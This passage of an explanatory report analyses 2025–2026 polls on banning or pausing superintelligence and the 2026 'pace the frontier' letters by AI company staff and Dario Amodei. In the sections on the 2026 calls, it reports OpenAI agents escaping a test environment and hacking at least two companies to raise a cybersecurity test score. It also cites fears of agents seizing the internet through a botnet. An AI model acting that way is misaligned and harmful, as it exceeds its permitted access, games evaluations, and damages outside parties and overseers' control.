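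Among the people who knew most about what AI could already do, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 49% of those who knew least, so ignorance alone did not explain the wariness.

### Whether 95% of Americans reject a race

The survey's finding that only 5% of Americans support the status quo doesn't mean that the other 95% don't want a race to superintelligence.

The 5% are people who thought the technology should be developed "as quickly as possible". Another answer was that companies should develop it through normal business processes, which describes what they were doing in 2025 at least as well. Bryson Gillette grouped the people who gave either answer as "bought in". For superhuman AI that group was 16%, so about 11% of adults chose normal business processes. A further 16% were "ambiguous", and about 4% fell into none of the groups. The 95% includes this 11%,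 16% and 4%, as well as the 64% who wanted to wait or never wanted superhuman AI at all.

Another result from the same survey suggests that the 5% is too low even as a measure of support for speed. When people rated each approach separately, 39% of those with the least knowledge of AI supported "unrestricted development". This group made up 15% of the sample, so the supporters in it alone represent nearly 6% of all adults. The total must be higher, because other groups supported it too, including 39% of daily AI users and 52% of people who work in AI.

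People also did not have to choose between racing and not racing. Fifty-nine percent thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. Some of them will have decided that the risks outweighed this reason, but very likely more than a few wanted their country to be in the race.

A campaigner could fairly say that about two in three American adults wanted superhuman AI to be developed only after it was proven safe, or never, and that about one in six were content with how companies were developing it.

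### The statement's wording, four months later

The Future of Life Institute later tested a principle very close to the statement itself. Its *AI Principles* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. They rated a principle that would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that this "can be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. Of those surveyed, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed, 24% weren't sure and 9% disagreed.

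The prohibition had strong support, with 69% in favour and 9% against, but it was the least popular of the five principles about keeping humans in charge. Between 76% and 85% agreed with the others, such as requiring a way to shut powerful systems down promptly. Far more people were unsure about the prohibition than about the other principles, possibly because they didn't know what superintelligence was or whether to believe in it.

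The voters had also just compared six pairs of opposing statements about AI. In the last pair, 80% preferred a statement that began with the view that AI should "serve people, not replace them" to one in favour of moving fast with few rules. Someone who has picked the cautious side several times in a row is likely to pick it again.

### A ban against guardrails

In June 2026 AIPI asked likely voters to choose between policies instead of approving them one at a time. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 of them on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. It offered three policies in pairs:

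- No regulation of AI systems themselves, with all responsibility for illegal activity falling on users.
- Guardrails, meaning mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced models, including measures to prevent them from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control.
- A ban, for the time being, on building any AI more powerful than today's, until more research has proved that such systems would be safe.

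| Choice | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was guardrails, although the ban was worded almost identically each time. So at least 42% of voters would choose a ban over no regulation but not over guardrails.

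The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) found a smaller effect of the same kind with local data centres. In its survey, 57% of respondents would rather have no data centre than one without any AI rules, but only 38% would refuse one if its AI systems had to meet safety standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), AIPI's report on the survey, concludes that support for a ban reads more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a call for prohibition.

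That is a sensible reading of these answers, but the question's wording favored guardrails. AIPI described them as preventing AI from escaping human control, which many supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to do with superintelligence. A voter who accepts that description would expect guardrails to provide the safety of a ban along with better AI. AIPI's report presents these questions as a test of regulation "with the counterargument attached", yet none of the three pairings includes an argument against guardrails, such as that they might not work.

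The ban was also much stricter than the one in FLI's statement. It would have covered anything more powerful than existing systems, so it would have stopped every leading company's next model. In that respect it resembles the 2023 letter, but it used today's best models as the threshold instead of GPT-4 and set a condition about safety instead of a six-month limit.

In one item much closer to the statement, however, AIPI asked whether companies should refrain from building AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them". Among respondents, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. This is the highest support for anything resembling a prohibition in any of these surveys. But the item was also rather easy to agree with, because it didn't mention a law or who would judge the demonstration, and it offered no competing policy.

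### Why FLI's survey and AIPI's can both be right

A voter who most wants strict regulation, would accept a ban if regulation weren't available, and strongly opposes leaving companies alone could give all of these answers without contradicting herself. She would tell Bryson Gillette that she supports both heavy regulation and an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. She would tell AIPI that she prefers a ban to no regulation, and guardrails to a ban.

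FLI's own figures suggest that many people think like this. Support was 73% for "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% for an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both, even though a company can't do both at once. These people can't all have been choosing a policy. Many probably wanted more caution and agreed with each proposal that offered it.

The bans in the two surveys also differed in scope. A voter who uses ChatGPT at work might support a ban on superintelligence and still want next year's chatbot. She would be among the 64% in FLI's survey and would reject AIPI's ban without contradicting herself. Neither survey asked respondents to choose between guardrails and a ban on superintelligence alone, so neither can show which more people would prefer.

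The surveys also differed in less important ways. FLI surveyed adults, while AIPI surveyed likely voters, and AI improved a great deal in the eight months between the two surveys. Each organisation also had some reason to like its result, because FLI wanted a prohibition and AIPI has advocated guardrails and oversight since it was founded in 2023. But both published enough of their questions for readers to see that respondents prefer regulation to a halt when regulation is an option, and would choose a halt over no action at all.

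People were less enthusiastic about working with other countries, which matters for plans to ban superintelligence by treaty. AIPI told voters that shared international standards could keep companies from moving to places with weaker rules, but could also hold America back while China carried on. Of these voters, 55% supported the standards and 26% opposed them. An agreement on standards is also far milder than one that lets foreign inspectors into American data centres.

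### Evidence that message testing shaped the statement

These findings show that wording, and above all the choice of alternatives, can change how popular a restriction looks. Whether FLI knew this in 2025 and wrote its demand accordingly is a separate question. Good evidence that it did would be a test carried out before FLI settled the text, and some sign that the results changed it.

Bryson Gillette finished the interviews for FLI's survey 17 days before the statement appeared, and described superhuman AI in much the same terms as FLI described superintelligence. FLI also called for public "buy-in" in the statement, and Bryson Gillette sorted people by whether they were "bought in". The people who wrote the survey and the statement had probably talked to each other. But more than 800 people had signed the statement by the time FLI published it, so FLI must have settled the wording some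 time earlier, quite possibly before it had the survey results.

The survey also doesn't seem to have been a test of the statement. Neither Bryson Gillette's report nor FLI's summary describes giving different people different versions of a demand, or comparing "prohibition" with "pause". The closest comparison is between expert-level AI, which 57% wanted delayed until proven safe or never developed, and superhuman AI, for which the figure was 64%. That small difference would be a mild reason to aim a ban at superintelligence, but FLI had other reasons, such as letting people keep the AI they already liked.

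YouGov's April 2023 experiment is the clearest case of randomised wording before the statement. YouGov ran it to check its own poll, and the changes in wording hardly affected the results. All three versions proposed the same six-month pause, so the experiment couldn't have shown campaigners whether a prohibition would win more support.

There is better evidence that campaigners valued polls for persuading politicians. In its September 2023 press release, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it would use polling to build relationships with lawmakers. A campaigner can use a poll to show politicians that voters agree with her without the poll influencing what she asks for.

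FLI's survey of February 2026 looks like a test of draft principles. A month later, the coalition that FLI had convened published its Pro-Human AI Declaration, which also includes a prohibition on superintelligence, so FLI was probably checking how voters responded to its wording. But the survey came four months after the earlier statement, too late to influence it, and voters saw only one version of the prohibition.

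These surveys contain no direct evidence that test results shaped the October 2025 demand, though FLI may have tested other versions of it privately, as campaign groups often do. The reasons FLI and Tegmark gave publicly, such as showing people how many others shared their worries and leaving the details to experts, don't depend on any survey.

If FLI had chosen the most popular demand, it would probably have asked for strict regulation. Regulation beat a pause by 19 points in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, and by 9 points in the survey FLI released three days before the statement. Polls could still have helped FLI choose among possible bans. Support was 24% for a ban on new AI research in 2023 and 63% for a ban on AI smarter than humans. That difference is a strong argument for naming superintelligence, and a campaigner could have seen it without running any tests.

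## The 2026 calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nine months earlier, no chief executive of an American frontier company had signed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) call to prohibit superintelligence. The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

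### A request for brakes

The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

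They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They set no threshold for which systems or projects the tools should cover, no duration for a slowdown, and no condition for ending one. They did say that the US government should act first.

Even the word "pace" can be read in different ways. In a statement to CNN, Anthropic took it to include "the ability to slow" development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, signed because the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, signed but promised to fight to make sure "we don't pause forever".

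Some journalists again reported a stronger demand than the signatories had made. Gold wrote that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reported more accurately, in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they wanted tools to slow it "if it ever becomes necessary".

FLI's Anthony Aguirre had made a similar request in 2023, when he called for brakes on AI development, and Barnett and Scher had called for an "Off Switch" in 2025. The employees' request was vaguer, but this time many of the people asking were developing AI themselves.

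OpenAI endorsed the letter, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had made a similar remark in 2023, and FLI had replied that the point was now.

### Why company staff could sign

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, credits the organisers for asking for preparation instead of immediate action and for avoiding words such as "pause" and "shutdown". People could therefore sign whether they thought a slowdown was premature or overdue.

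Dean Ball, the best-known critic of FLI's 2025 statement, signed the employees' letter; by July 2026 he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when it would be necessary to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to plan how to do it. The letter's request for tools doesn't commit anyone to the government monopoly he had feared, but tools strong enough to control the pace of every frontier developer would give governments much of the same power.

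Many signatories mentioned competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, so the world had to coordinate "to survive". His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted democratic processes, not individual laboratories, to set the pace. Viemccoy called the letter the first of its kind that seemed reasonable, because it asked the government for something the laboratories couldn't do on their own. Competition helps explain why staff preferred the letter to a voluntary halt, but it is a weaker explanation for why they preferred it to FLI's prohibition, since a ban on superintelligence would also apply to everyone.

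The prohibition's critics inside the companies also opposed it because they wanted to build the technology. Viemccoy hoped for a future with many artificial superintelligences and did not want an endless series of "unachievable gates". Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People who expect benefits this large can accept a delay much more easily than a ban that might never end.

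Events had also changed some people's minds. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now he half wished they were harder to find. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had worked on testing AI's abilities for three years and was still shocked by the recent pace.

Signing had also become safer than in 2025, when at least one employee didn't sign FLI's statement because he feared for his career. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive was among the signatories, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publicly backed the letter. Some people were still wary, and 267 of the 1,134 signatories are anonymous in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list made on the first day.

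The signatories were a minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with employee numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Many of the others may never have been asked, so these figures don't show that they disagreed. Mowshowitz also notes that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

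### Amodei's extra year or two

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the employees and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement). His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

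He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators much the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
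3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

The second step may be illegal without government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. For the third, Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He compared it to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it barely possible.

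Infobae objected that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others monitor it, not to slow down. That is true, but rivals would be unlikely to agree to a common limit if nobody could check that it was being followed.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped it would give researchers "even an extra year or two" to improve alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. He didn't specify which capabilities were critical, or what researchers would have to achieve before companies could speed up again.

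He hoped to delay critical models by a year or two, not to halt development for that long. If those models were two years away at the current pace, companies could delay them by one year by slowing to two-thirds of that pace for three years, or by two years by slowing to half of it for four. If the models were only one year away, a two-year delay would require slowing to a third of the current pace.

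A delay of this length would be hard to achieve without China. In his November follow-up, Amodei wrote that American laboratories rarely led Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If only American companies slowed down, they would probably lose their whole lead before they had gained two years. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wanted to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. His plan depends on either an agreement with China or restrictions that work unusually well.

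Amodei also argued that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

This is close to the case for Scott Alexander's "surgical pause", and it is a good argument about alignment research. But nobody needed more capable models to start on the safety protocols and regulation that FLI also wanted in 2023. Amodei himself wrote in September that society needed more time for public deliberation, and some of that time would have been useful in 2023.

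### How other companies and governments replied

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying public release is a weaker way to slow down, because a company could still use the capabilities internally to build its next model.

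Some American politicians had already adopted the phrase. On 4 September, the lawmakers who had led the passage of three state laws on frontier AI called on laboratories to work together. They argued in a letter that coordinated efforts to pace the frontier were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

The two governments whose cooperation mattered most were hostile. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

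Amodei and Altman made their case to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with new global institutions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, insisted that countries should be free to choose their own AI technology, according to Business Standard's *For humanity's sake, please control the AI we created*. Using a softer word than "pause" had won over company executives but made little difference to these governments.

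### A step towards prohibition or a substitute for it

The day after the meeting, FLI published Aguirre's *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Aguirre welcomed the calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building", but wanted practical solutions because the situation was urgent. He evidently saw pacing as helpful but not enough. His welcome is weak evidence that FLI would settle for pacing, since FLI had included a prohibition on superintelligence in the Pro-Human AI Declaration only six months before.

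MIRI's Nate Soares had replied to the employees' letter in July, clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and was glad it existed, especially for its clarity about automated research. But he thought ordinary readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories meant AI that could replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or human oversight could contain AI that was rapidly improving itself.

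Soares objected to "pace" as a weasel word. He wanted the employees to write that society might need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with most of this but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures, and he supported the wording the organisers chose.

MIRI also offered some of its research as a starting point for the tools the employees wanted. One result was that an inspector with enough information about a computation can reproduce a model's internal numbers exactly. MIRI's draft treaty had suggested checking a company's declared work by rerunning it, and this result would make that easier. Inspectors would need methods like this to enforce either a speed limit or a ban, so supporters of a ban have good reason to support work on pacing.

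Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed FLI's 2025 statement, became more optimistic about the future after the employees' letter. He and Soares treated the letter as a step forward. The halts that PauseAI and ControlAI want depend on much the same ability to check who is training what. But Amodei wanted frontier training to continue, so either group would have to give up most of its demand to accept his plan as sufficient.

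Some people still called for a ban in the autumn of 2026, though it had not become the common demand. In September, the month of Amodei's essay, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Company leaders were then asking for a slower pace, which Amodei, at least, meant as an alternative to a halt.

### Fixed waiting periods return

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits were great, and that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

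He did, however, want to prevent any company from letting a model build its successor with no human involvement. He called this dangerous and thought it might soon become possible. He proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exception for safety work.

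This restriction lasts a fixed time and restarts with each new model. If AI could one day train its own successor almost instantly, a 90-day wait would still limit it to about four generations a year and a 60-day wait to about six, while Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. Training takes much longer than that, so the real numbers would be lower. During the wait, a company could still use people and older AI systems to work on its next model.

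Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Like FLI's "at least 6 months" in 2023, this is a minimum, and Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company therefore sets the condition and judges whether it has met it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or could confirm the delay. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days before the essay, and its products kept appearing on schedule. Tech Trenches accepted that there had probably been some delay, because Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could in principle check such claims, but Mowshowitz's *On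 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reported that laboratories were not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

One company's delay also does little to slow frontier AI development overall. Freedom Bunker noted that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A law would deal with this, but the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expected large companies to write the rules in their own favour. Ball had raised similar worries about Tegmark's licensing scheme.

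Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, he and the campaigners disagree mainly about whether such an agreement is possible, and better inspections might help resolve that. Mowshowitz suspected that Amodei would oppose a full pause even under a well-enforced agreement, because of AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely.
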